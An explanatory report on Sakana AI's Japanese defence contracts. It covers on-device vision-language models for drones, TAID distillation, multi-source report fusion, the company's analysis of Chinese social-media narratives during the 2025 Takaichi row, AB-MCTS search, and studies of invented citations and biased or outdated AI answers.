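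The company has also been looking for people with experience in intelligence work. On 11 November 2026 it appointed two Americans as senior advisers. Michael Rogers is a retired admiral who led the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, and Tom Moran served six times as a station chief for the Central Intelligence Agency. They will advise on defence and cybersecurity, but Sakana AI doesn't say whether they will work on the Headquarters contract.

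### The two contracts side by side

Both contracts run until the end of fiscal 2027, which makes them even easier to confuse. Work on one could help the other, since software that combines reports from several sources might be useful in both. But a good result in one would be little evidence of success in the other, because an analyst in Tokyo may have hours to check a summary of news reports, while a soldier with a handheld terminal may have seconds to act on a description of a drone's pictures.

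| | DISTI contract | Headquarters contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer** | DISTI, an institute of ATLA | Ministry of Defense, with the Headquarters' analysis department taking applications |
| **User** | Ground Self-Defense Force (intended) | Intelligence analysts at the Headquarters |
| **Data** | Images, sound and other data from land, sea and air, according to Bell | Public information, free or paid, with protected information on paper only |
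| **Output** | Research towards a system for faster decisions, and a small vision-language model for drones and portable terminals | A trial model, a survey of AI technology, a study of problems and remedies, and a final report |
| **End date** | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2028 |

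## How can a small model on a drone or handset report what it sees?

The DISTI contract includes a small vision-language model for drones and portable terminals. Running the model on the device itself is useful to an army because radio links in the field are often slow, and an enemy can jam them or use them to find the sender.

Suppose a drone photographs a harbour over a link that carries 64 kilobits per second, the rate of one digital telephone call. A 5-megabyte photograph contains 40 million bits, so sending it takes 625 seconds, more than ten minutes. A 200-byte written report contains 1,600 bits and takes 0.025 seconds. Japanese characters usually take three bytes each, so the report can hold about fifty of them plus the time, position and number of boats.

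A burst lasting a fortieth of a second is much harder for an enemy to locate than a ten-minute transmission, because the enemy has less time to trace it. If jamming blocks the burst, the device can repeat it until a copy gets through.

But whoever receives the text can't check it against the picture. The drone could attach a 10-kilobyte thumbnail, which takes another 1.25 seconds to send. It could also keep the original on board until it lands, though this only helps if the drone comes back.

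Sakana AI's job advertisement *Software Engineer (Defense and Intelligence)* asks for experience in at least two of six fields. These include drones and other embedded devices, Android apps, and software that runs across a mesh network, in which devices pass messages to one another, when communications are restricted. The Ministry of Defense is trying a similar approach in orbit. In January 2026 it hired NTT Data to build a prototype satellite that would combine data from various satellites on board and communicate directly with other military equipment.

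### From pixels to a sentence

A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, a language model and a small part that connects them. The encoder divides the picture into squares and turns each square into a list of numbers describing what is in it and how it relates to its surroundings. The connecting part converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture like a few hundred extra words placed before an instruction such as "list the boats". It calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the report is finished.

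Details can disappear before the image reaches the language model. If a boat is 40 pixels wide in a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, shrinking the photograph to 448 pixels across, a common input size, leaves the boat less than five pixels wide. The software could instead cut the photograph into tiles of that size and encode each at full resolution, but it would need 63 tiles to cover the whole photograph, and the drone would take far longer to produce a report.

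The memory a model needs depends mostly on how many parameters it has, the values that training adjusts. A parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs 144 gigabytes, far more than a phone or a small drone has. A model with 2 billion needs 4 gigabytes, or 1 gigabyte if engineers store each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

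Speed is a problem too, because a typical model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory to produce each word. On a device whose memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second, the 72-billion-parameter model would take almost three seconds per word, even if it fit. The four-bit small model would take about 0.02 seconds. A bigger computer would help, but it would add weight and use battery power the drone needs to fly.

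### Why small models learn badly from large ones

Developers can train a small model directly on text, but it usually learns more by distillation from a large one. Sakana AI gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Sakana AI develops efficient methods for". In ordinary training, the small model learns only that the next word is "AI". In distillation, the small model (the student) is also trained on the large model's (the teacher's) probabilities for the next word, which are 35% for "AI", 25% for "ML" and 15% for "LLM", so it learns which other words would have been reasonable.

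A student model often learns less from a much larger teacher than from one closer to its own size. The student has too few parameters to reproduce everything the teacher does, so it can only approximate the teacher, and the usual training methods produce poor approximations.

The standard method minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to any word the teacher rates as likely. A student that can't match the teacher everywhere then spreads its probability too widely, which is called mode averaging. Some researchers reverse the measure, which penalises the student for giving a high probability to words the teacher rates as unlikely. The student then tends to concentrate its probability on a few words and give too little to the rest, which is called mode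 collapse. On a drone, mode averaging might produce vague descriptions of ordinary boats, while a collapsed model might call every boat a fishing boat.

### How TAID moves the target

Sakana AI's method, Temporally Adaptive Interpolated Distillation (TAID), gives the student an easy target at first and makes it harder during training. Shing, Misaki and colleagues (2025), in *TAID*, define the target as a blend of the two models:

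target = softmax((1 − *t*) × student's scores + *t* × teacher's scores)

The scores are the raw numbers, or logits, that a model gives to each possible next word. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *t* sets how much the teacher contributes to the target, from 0, where the target is the student's own current output, to 1, where it is the teacher's.

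Suppose a model is describing some boats at a pier and has to choose between "fishing", "patrol" and "ferry". The teacher scores them 3, 1 and 0, and the student scores them 1, 2 and 0, so the student wrongly prefers "patrol". With *t* at 0.4, the blended score for "fishing" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. For "patrol" it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and for "ferry" it stays at 0. Softmax gives these probabilities:

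| Value of *t* | "fishing" | "patrol" | "ferry" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (student only) | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | 41.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 75.7% | 18.7% | 5.6% |
| 1 (teacher only) | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

At 0.4, the right word already ranks first in the target, but only narrowly. The KL divergence between this target and the student is 0.16, about a fifth of the 0.81 between the teacher and the student. The table keeps the student's scores fixed for simplicity. In real training, the student improves after every step, and the software calculates the next target from its new scores.

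The software also has to decide how fast to raise *t*, which typically starts between 0.2 and 0.4. After each step it adds:

increase in *t* = α × sigmoid(*m*) × (1 − *t*)

Here α is a small constant, typically 0.0005, and *m* is a running average of how much the student's error has fallen, as a fraction of the previous error. At each step the average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the newest result. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. When *m* is 0, *t* rises by 0.00015 per step when it is at 0.4, but by only 0.000025 when it is at 0.9. A second rule keeps *t* on or above a straight line that reaches 1 at the end of training.

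Shing and colleagues call this schedule adaptive because it responds to the student's progress, but the response is weak. Even if the error fell by 10% at every step, sigmoid(*m*) would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.525. The factor (1 − *t*) mostly determines how fast *t* rises, and it slows the rise whether or not the student is learning. With the settings from one of the paper's experiments, *t* would be about 0.9 halfway through training, compared with 0.7 on a straight line. The student therefore spends much more of its training close to the full teacher.

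Shing and colleagues also prove that, in the simpler problem of fitting a curve to data, the student won't collapse if the teacher's signal is strong enough, whereas a student that learns only from its own output eventually will. The proof doesn't cover language models themselves, so evidence that the method works on them has to come from experiments.

### What the experiments found

Shing and colleagues first trained small models to follow instructions, using about 150,000 conversations and three teacher-student pairs. GPT-4 scored the students' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test. In the table, "best rival" means the other distillation method that did best for that pair.

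| Teacher → student (parameters) | No teacher | Standard KL | Best rival | TAID, straight-line *t* | TAID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) → TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 2.00 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 3.44 | 4.05 |
| Llama-2 (6.7 billion) → TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 3.94 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.18 | 4.27 |
| StableLM Zephyr (2.8 billion) → Pythia (0.4 billion) | 2.57 | 2.74 | 2.97 | 2.88 | 3.05 |

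TAID scored highest in all three pairs, but with a straight-line schedule it would have lost to the best rival in two of them. A pass through the data took TAID 0.7 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, compared with 2 hours for DistiLLM and 9.8 for GKD, two rival methods that have the student generate text during training. TAID improved the students, but they remained weak, all scoring below 4.3 out of 10.

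In longer training on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), TAID's advantage nearly vanished. It averaged 40.10 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 39.91 for standard KL.

The experiment on large teachers supports the method better. Shing and colleagues trained a student model of 70 million parameters with teachers of four sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested it on predicting the last word of passages. As the teacher grew, the accuracy of TAID's student rose slightly, from 20.8% to 22.0%. With Skew KL, a rival method that uses a fixed blend, it fell from 18.7% to 18.2%.

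TAID seems to prevent mode collapse, since students trained with it gave rare words nearly five times as much probability as students trained with reversed KL. The evidence that it fixes mode averaging is thin, because its students gave the teacher's ten most likely words a combined probability of 0.218, hardly more than the 0.216 under standard KL.

Shing and colleagues then used TAID to build two finished models. They trained the language model, TAID-LLM-1.5B, using a teacher model with 72 billion parameters. It averaged 52.27 on seven tests, compared with 51.31 for SmolLM-1.7B and 46.19 for Qwen2-1.5B. A single trivia test accounts for about half of its lead over Qwen2-1.5B.

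The vision-language model, TAID-VLM-2B, matters more for drones. It was made by training InternVL2-2B, which has roughly 2 billion parameters, with InternVL2-8B, which has roughly 8 billion, as the teacher. It averaged 56.43 on eight tests, compared with 53.96 for InternVL2-2B without the extra training and 53.60 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision, which is twice as large.

Nearly all of TAID-VLM-2B's improvement over InternVL2-2B comes from HallusionBench, a yes-or-no test of whether a model gives false answers about pictures, where the score rose from 38.0 to 56.8. Without that test, TAID-VLM-2B averages 56.4 and InternVL2-2B averages 56.2. Fewer false answers would be useful in a military report. But writing a report is much closer to the task in MM-Vet, which asks for free-form answers about pictures, than to answering yes or no, and the MM-Vet score fell from 39.7 to 35.1. The paper doesn't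 compare TAID-VLM-2B with a model trained on the same pictures by another method, so the new training data may explain some of the gain.

These results date from January 2025, and small models have improved quickly since. Google's Gemma 3n, released in June 2025, accepts pictures, sound and text, and its smaller version runs in about 2 gigabytes of memory. In October 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a 2-billion-parameter version of its Qwen3-VL model that also handles video. Sakana AI would therefore probably start from a newer student model than the one in the paper.

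The choice of teacher is more limited. TAID requires the teacher's scores for at least the most likely words, and both models have to use the same vocabulary so that their scores can be compared. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide all this, so the teacher will probably be a downloadable model from the same family as the student.

### What Sakana AI has run on small devices

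Sakana AI and the Institute of Science Tokyo built TinySwallow-1.5B, a small language model that writes Japanese on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection. According to the model's information page, *TinySwallow-1.5B*, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 32 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Sakana AI then trained the model further on Japanese text. The page describes it as an experimental prototype that is not for commercial use or "deployment in mission-critical environments".

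TinySwallow can't process images, and Sakana AI describes TAID-VLM-2B as an English model. Soldiers in the GSDF would need a small model that can process images and report in Japanese, and joining two finished models isn't enough to combine those abilities. Memory is also a difficulty because the model has to hold everything it is processing, including hundreds of pieces of each image. Sakana AI worked on this problem in fiscal 2024 in a project funded by NEDO, a government agency. According to a NEDO summary, one design cut this memory use to a fifth.

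The company has also shown a drone that acts on what its camera sees. In one of Sato's examples from November 2025, a user tells a drone to photograph the surroundings if it finds a wildfire. The model detects a fire in the camera image and issues commands to move forward and take a picture. In a video demonstration, the drone's instructions were to find a tank, get as close as possible and observe it, turn to look for others, and land. The demonstration took place in a room, so the tanks were presumably models. It isn't clear whether the AI ran on the drone or on a computer nearby. The slide still contains a drafting note about whether to emphasise running on the device.

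A model can recognize a tank in a room much more easily than one under a camouflage net in the rain. When a model fails in the field, the usual fix is to send the pictures back to specialists and wait weeks for a new version. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DIU Contract Advances Rapid Edge AI Retraining for Counter-Drone Systems* (2026) describes an American attempt to do this within hours. The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) hired two companies, Vizgard and Syzygy Integration, to demonstrate retraining on the field device, so that operators can flag a mistake and get a corrected model without any data leaving the device. Sakana AI hasn't announced anything similar for its military work.

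### One picture from many reports

The DISTI contract also calls for a system that combines data from land, sea and air. In Sato's slides, software determines what needs doing, sends orders to several aircraft, analyses what they collect and compiles a single report. Sakana AI hasn't disclosed how the system would merge reports that overlap or conflict, so the method below is an inference from what any such system has to do.

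Reports from different devices are easier to merge if each has separate fields for the time, position, type, number and confidence, which ordinary software can compare. Descriptions such as "several boats near the pier" and "small craft to the north" are hard to compare, but a sentence like these can follow the fields for human readers.

Suppose a drone reports four boats at 06:10, and at 06:12 a soldier's terminal reports three boats 400 metres from that position. A boat moving at 5 metres per second covers 600 metres in two minutes, so these could be the same boats, with one hidden from the soldier. They could also be two separate groups, seven boats in total. Software that treats any reports more than 100 metres apart as separate would count seven. A better system would keep both possibilities open and send a drone to take one picture of the whole harbour.

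If two reports clearly describe the same boat, the system can combine their positions. Suppose a drone puts a moored boat 100 metres from the pier with a typical error of 30 metres, and a soldier puts it at 150 metres with a typical error of 60. The standard method weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its error, so the drone's estimate counts four times as much as the soldier's. The combined position is 110 metres from the pier with a typical error of about 27 metres, slightly smaller than the drone's.

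Duplicate reports are more dangerous than conflicting ones. On a mesh network, the same report can arrive by several routes. Suppose a drone starts from even odds and becomes 80% sure that a boat is a patrol vessel, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the software receives that report three times and treats each copy as new evidence, it raises the odds to 64 to 1 and displays 98%, even though the second and third copies add no information.

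To prevent this, each report can carry a code identifying the device and observation it came from, so that the software counts each observation only once. The code won't help when a soldier hears the drone's report over the radio and enters it as a personal sighting, or when three drones running the same model all mistake the same rock for a boat.

The merged picture also has to show how old its information is. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a boat that can travel at 5 metres per second may be anywhere within 3 kilometres of where the drone saw it. A dot on the map would overstate how precisely the army knows the boat's position, so the map should show a circle that grows until somebody sees the boat again.

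Some things can't be detected from any single report. DARPA's *Semantically Aware ISR*, a description of surveillance research, gives examples such as a vehicle stopped where vehicles don't normally stop, or vegetation that somebody has disturbed gradually over many frames. It says both object detectors and large vision-language models are weak at detecting these because the evidence is spread over space and time. A small model that writes one report per picture would probably do worse. It would have to report even an ordinary-looking parked truck so that software with a week of earlier reports could detect that no truck had parked there before. But if every device reported every truck, the messages would exceed the capacity of a slow link.

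Other parts of the ministry are working on this problem. In November 2025 ATLA's Ground Systems Research Center presented a surveillance network in which one operator controls many unmanned vehicles. The Joint Staff, which coordinates the three services, has been developing new command and control software with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries since fiscal 2024. In an April 2026 report that does not represent the ministry's official view, the Defense Science and Technology Board expected the services to test AI in that software only after it enters use at the end of fiscal 2026. That would leave about a year of the DISTI contract to try field reports with a working command system, if the ministry decides to connect the two.

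## How does Sakana AI's software analyse public information, and what has it shown?

By December 2025 Sakana AI was using its software to study how arguments about Japan and China spread on social media. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper that worked with the company, published results in March 2026. The study is Sakana AI's best-documented intelligence analysis.

The subject was a diplomatic row between Japan and China. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could amount to a "survival-threatening situation". In Japanese law, this means an attack on a country close to Japan that endangers Japan itself, and in such a situation the SDF may fight even if nobody has attacked Japan. Tension rose sharply only about ten days after the two countries' leaders met, according to the Japan Forum on International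 Relations, a research institute in Tokyo.

### From a million posts to an explanation

Sakana AI (2026) reported that its system analysed more than 1.1 million posts. At ten seconds per post, one person would need about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, which summarises the Yomiuri's article, gives a smaller total of 400,000 posts critical of Japan. About 320,000 came from X, in Japanese, English and Chinese, and the rest from Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. The totals probably differ because 1.1 million posts were collected and the software then identified 400,000 of them as critical. The posts from X run from 24 October, two weeks before Takaichi's answer, to 17 January, so they also show how much criticism there was on an ordinary day.

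Next, language models identify which narrative each post supports. A narrative is a claim or story that many posts share, even if some never state it outright. In Sakana AI's example, a post demanded that Takaichi retract her "erroneous statement". The system filed the post under interference in the Taiwan issue, though a search for the word "Taiwan" would have missed it.

The example slightly overstates the software's advantage over keyword search, because any analyst would also have searched for "Takaichi". But keyword searches do fail on sarcasm, and an analyst would need separate keyword lists for three languages. A language model handles both problems better, but it can also attribute to a writer a claim they never made. For example, a Japanese voter who supports Taiwan and merely thinks the prime minister spoke carelessly might demand a retraction in the same words.

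The system then looks for narratives it hasn't yet found, using what Sakana AI calls "novelty search". In AI research, the term usually means a search that favours results unlike earlier ones. That would suit this task, because the most common complaint would otherwise dominate the results. The system uses three different language models and sorts the detailed narratives they find into broader groups. For instance, "Japan is meddling in Taiwan" and "Japan is rearming" might both belong under "Japan is a threat again".

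Junya Ishii, a project manager on Sakana AI's defence team, showed an analysis of the same row to a study group in Tokyo on 17 December. According to *AI×インテリジェンス 認知戦での活用* (2025), the report of the meeting by the Nakasone Peace Institute think tank, he showed how each group of narratives had spread and what influence it had. The analysis also covered how extreme the posts were, how likely they were to be propaganda, and how they related to diplomatic events.

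Ishii also demonstrated a fact-checking tool. It identified errors in a Chinese foreign ministry statement and flagged foreign reports that Japan had "declared it would defend Taiwan" as inaccurate, giving specific reasons each time. Fact-checking is easier than explaining a campaign, because anyone can compare such a report with the record of what Takaichi said.

In the last automated step, AI proposes hypotheses to explain the pattern and gives the reasoning and data behind each one, so an analyst can examine the evidence, ask for another round of analysis and discard weak ideas. One hypothesis was that China first worked out a unified strategy after Takaichi's answer and only then began criticising Japan on a large scale. The Yomiuri tested it by interviewing people in both governments and consulting experts.

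### The "silent six days"

The hypothesis rests mainly on timing, as The Asia Business Daily's summary shows:

| November 2025 | Diplomatic events | Posts critical of Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 7 | Takaichi answers in parliament | Few over the first three days |
| Monday 10 | China's foreign ministry criticises her | A brief rise, then a fall |
| Thursday 13 to Friday 14 | China summons the Japanese ambassador | A sharp surge |

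The Yomiuri concluded that China had probably watched Japan's reaction for six days before deciding what to do. It found a similar pattern in Weibo accounts affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. These accounts are probably better evidence than the posts on X, because the people who run them have a strong reason to wait for an official line, while an ordinary user may be slow to hear the news.

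The answer came on a Friday, which partly explains the silence. Two of the first three quiet days fell on a weekend, when ministries publish less and people have less to share.

The surge would also be likely if users were reacting to the news, because people post about events such as a government summoning an ambassador. Suppose such a surge has a 90% chance of happening if Beijing spent six days on a strategy, and an 80% chance if users were only following events. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, seeing the surge would raise the probability of the strategy explanation from 50% to only about 53%.

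A third possibility is that Beijing had prepared the campaign before Takaichi spoke. Sinopsis' *China’s “Special Cognitive Warfare Operation” Against Japan and Its Trajectory* argues that the Chinese leadership saw her answer as an opportunity and used it as a pretext. On this view, the six days were the time it took to launch an existing plan.

Separate evidence shows that at least one Chinese official was planning to discredit Takaichi before her answer in parliament. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had tried to use the chatbot to undermine support for her, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI dated these attempts to mid-October, about three weeks before the answer. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from people posing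 as foreigners, and posts stirring up anger over American tariffs.

This makes a Chinese campaign against Takaichi more believable, but it makes it less likely that the strategy came after her answer. Both could still be true if a police office ran its own operation in October and the central government settled on a national strategy in November. Daily post counts can't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict a surge in mid-November.

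The interviews gave the hypothesis only limited support. One Japanese official told the Yomiuri that decision-making inside China is a black box but that the finding didn't seem out of place. This was an informed opinion, but the official had no direct view of the decision. Sakana AI goes further in its English announcement, saying that the newspaper "independently verified" the hypothesis. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Yomiuri concluded that a Chinese government campaign was highly likely. The newspaper was also a partner in the analysis, so its check was less independent than an outsider's would have been.

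The article appeared on 23 March 2026, the last day for companies to apply for the Headquarters contract. The next day, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi called the analysis "an impressive piece of work" but declined to evaluate individual investigations, according to 24watchin's *Japan Warns of China’s Expanding Cognitive Warfare*. He also said his ministry would use AI to strengthen its own information gathering.

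A week later the Yomiuri and Sakana AI reported that China might have run a similar operation around Japan's lower house election in February. This time the posts emphasised English more, according to the archived summary of Yahoo! News Japan's *中国 2月の衆院選時も認知戦か* (2026). Commentators thought the target was foreign journalists and policymakers, and the effect on the election result was limited. Counting posts can't measure that effect, because the count doesn't show whether anyone believed them or changed their vote.

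### The missing numbers

Sakana AI hasn't published an error rate for the labels its models gave the posts. It could estimate one by having people check 1,000 random posts, which would take about a working day at 30 seconds each. If they disagreed with 60 labels, the error rate would be about 6%, give or take 1.5 percentage points.

The timing of the errors matters as much as their rate. Errors spread evenly over the 12 weeks would not change the shape of the curve. But a news account reporting the ambassador's summons would have had to repeat China's complaints, and if the models counted such posts as criticism of Japan, the surge would look bigger than it was.

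Other developers have published some evidence of this kind. TDAI Lab, a company that reported to Japan's communications ministry on a system for classifying narratives, tested its classifier on a benchmark and found that it outperformed earlier research. However, the system was built to summarise thousands of comments, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well software would handle a million posts in three languages.

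Sakana AI also hasn't compared its system with analysts working alone, although it claims in its Japanese announcement that AI finds insights humans cannot. The English version mentions only insights "hidden in massive datasets". The main finding is a curve showing a surge in critical posts, which an analyst with a list of keywords and a spreadsheet might have found in an afternoon. A trial in which outsiders judged analysts' work with and without the software would test the claim.

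The number of rejected hypotheses is also missing. In its Japanese announcement, Sakana AI calls the hypotheses its AI generates "countless". If 100 of them were wrong and each had a 5% chance of fitting the posts well by luck, about five would look convincing. Readers need to know how many hypotheses the team rejected, and why, to judge how impressive the remaining one is.

A more basic criticism is that narratives may be the wrong thing to study. Newsweek Japan's *認知戦の専門家は「幻」と戦っている…欧米507本の報告書分析で見えた最大の死角* describes a review of 507 reports by 13 Western institutions on influence operations. The review found that many experts focus on narratives and who is speaking, and overlook the money, bots and networks that amplify a message.

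In another case that the Yomiuri covered, a company examined the accounts involved. The Asia Business Daily reported that each had made only a few posts or replies, apparently because a platform may treat repeated posts as spam and lock the account. Ordinary anger does not easily explain this behaviour, so it could help distinguish a campaign from a popular reaction. An analyst would want both methods, to find the message and check whether somebody is pushing it.

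### How several models can search together

In its account of the Yomiuri work, Sakana AI doesn't explain how the job was divided among the three models. The company has published a method for using several models together, called Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS). Sakana AI's *UnMaskFork* groups AB-MCTS with Fugu, a product that coordinates several models, in one line of research on collective intelligence.

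To get a better answer from a language model, AB-MCTS chooses at every step between generating a new answer and revising an earlier one. Simpler methods do only one of these. Asking the same question many times and keeping the best reply leaves promising drafts unimproved. Asking once and revising repeatedly wastes effort if the first attempt was misguided.

To choose, the software needs a score between 0 and 1 for each answer. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of the method. In one, the software starts with a weak assumption, equivalent to one imaginary answer with a score of 0.5, and updates it with the real scores.

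Suppose two new answers scored 0.2 and 0.4, while three revisions scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The estimate for another new answer is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or about 0.37. For another revision it is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.65. The software draws a random score for each option from the range that the evidence so far makes plausible, and takes the option with the higher draw. With these numbers, it would still try a new answer about one time in five, whereas if it always took the higher estimate, it would never try one. As evidence builds up, the ranges narrow and it picks the option with the lower estimate less often.

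When several models are available, the software also picks which one to use in a similar way. It starts with a mix and gradually uses the models that score well on that problem more often. A model can also build on another's wrong answer. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a wrong answer, and models from DeepSeek and Google used it as a hint to reach the right one.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports results on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern changing, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. The models wrote the rule as a computer program, which was scored by the share of examples it got right. The models had up to 250 attempts per puzzle.

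| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---:|
| o4-mini, asked repeatedly | 23% (about 28) |
| o4-mini with AB-MCTS | 27.5% (33) |
| Three models with AB-MCTS, any attempt correct | Over 30% (more than 36) |
| Three models with AB-MCTS, two final answers allowed | 19.2% (23) |

AB-MCTS solved about five more puzzles than simple repetition, and using extra models added a few more. Newer models have since beaten all these scores, so the comparison between methods is now more useful than the scores.

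In tests on programming contests, Misaki and colleagues found that AB-MCTS beat both repeated asking and an older form of tree search when it could make enough attempts. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the advantage became clear only after 64 attempts. Results on three machine-learning tasks were more mixed, and in one of them a version of AB-MCTS did slightly worse than repeated asking.

The last row of the table matters most for intelligence work. The search found a correct answer to more than 36 puzzles, but when a simple rule had to choose two answers to submit for each, only 23 were solved. The software therefore failed to pick the right answer in over a third of the searches that had found one. An analyst with a long list of hypotheses about Beijing's intentions has the same problem of choosing the right one, and has no worked examples to test them on.

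Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a reliable way to score answers, which can be hard to build. Tests can show whether a program works, but no test can show whether China's leaders spent six days deliberating. Developers could have another language model grade each hypothesis instead. But if that model gives fluent explanations higher scores than clumsy ones, a longer search will mostly improve fluency rather than accuracy.

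Sakana AI described this difficulty in November 2026 when it updated Marlin, a research agent for businesses. It wrote that evaluating quality is itself the difficult part when there is no single right answer, and that more computing doesn't produce consistent quality without a settled way to judge the output. The new version repeatedly checks its own conclusions, which may catch careless reasoning but can't supply evidence the agent never found.

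Open-source analysts, who work only from public information, could help to fill this gap. In 2026 Sakana AI formed a partnership with one group of them, DEEP DIVE. If a video posted online is said to show a warship off an island, an analyst can compare the coastline in the video with a map and look for the ship in a satellite picture from that day. Checks like these would give the developers confirmed answers to score the software against, at least for questions about where and when something happened.

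### Adding signals and imagery

The Headquarters contract limits the trial software to public data, but the analysts who will test it also work with secret signals and imagery. Signals could help most with the question the Yomiuri's posts left open, which is whether Beijing planned the campaign in advance. Suppose the Headquarters intercepted a message from before 7 November that ordered officials to prepare a campaign, and that such a message is 20 times as likely to turn up if Beijing had planned ahead as if it had not. The message would raise a 50% probability of advance planning to about 95%, a far larger increase than the surge in posts produced.

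The software would have to treat an intercepted message differently from a post, because a system that ranks narratives by how many people repeat them would give one intercept almost no weight against a million posts. It would also need to record how the message was obtained and whether the sender might have expected somebody to be listening, because a planted message would mislead analysts.

Satellite images would add facts that posts can't reliably provide. Thousands of people might write that the forty boats were heading for the island while an image showed them at anchor. To detect the contradiction, the system would need a time and place for both the posts and the image, and posts often include neither. An image wouldn't show why the boats had come, so analysts would still need the text and the signals.

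Secrecy would also probably limit the search to downloadable models on approved computers. If one sentence of a report depended on an intercept, the whole report might become secret, so the software would have to link each sentence to its sources. Staff could then remove the secret parts and send the rest to more readers.

Testing an explanation would also become harder with intercepts. The Yomiuri's reporters could ask officials in both countries what they thought of their hypothesis. An analyst who did that with a hypothesis based on an intercept would reveal that Japan had been listening, so the few colleagues with permission to see the intercept would have to check the explanation instead.

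## What could make the analysis wrong, and would people notice?

Anyone checking an AI-assisted report has to find mistakes that read like correct text. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how often commercial products make the kinds of error the ministry warned of in its tender notice for the Headquarters contract.

### Invented facts and citations

A language model writes an invented claim the same way it writes a true one, by choosing words that are likely to come next. Web addresses are especially easy to invent because they follow patterns. A model that has processed thousands of addresses from a defence ministry's website can produce an address containing a believable date and title for a press release that never existed.

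In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of addresses failed both checks. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.

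Research agents, which search in several steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that do a single search. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, and the combined figure is closer to Google's because its agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the addresses. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per answer on average, about 15 of them invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents invent addresses by blending patterns from the pages they retrieve.

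Software can catch most of these errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works, and the share of dead addresses fell from 5–16% to less than 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still dead. This could be a problem for the Headquarters if secrecy prevents it from using the strongest models. A computer with no internet connection couldn't test web addresses, so it would have to check citations against its own library of documents.

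A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

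Experts often miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 citing at least one work that doesn't exist. The reviewers of these papers knew better than almost anyone that language models invent references. In medicine, a study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Reviewers rarely look up every reference, and an official with ten minutes to read a report probably won't either.

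### Old and one-sided information

Unless a model searches for newer information, it describes the world as it was when its training data ended. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope several months after his death, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. An analyst's assistant could similarly identify someone who left the post last month as a fleet's current commander.

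That example comes from a test of AI assistants by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. EBU (2025), the European broadcasters' union, reported major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, including invented details and outdated information. The full report by EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of answers, most often with sources. The share of answers about BBC content with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing. Models have improved a great deal since then, but newer models also go out of date.

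One-sided sources are harder to detect because every document may be recent and genuine. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, describes this problem in Russian. Russian law suppresses other views on certain subjects, so Russian-language web pages about them mostly repeat the state's position. A model trained on those pages learns that position as if most Russian speakers freely held it.

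A study in *Nature*, which NPR also describes, similarly found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. Sakana AI's software analyses posts in Japanese, English and Chinese, so its explanation of a diplomatic row might depend on the language of the instructions. Analysts could check by asking the same question in all three languages and comparing the answers.

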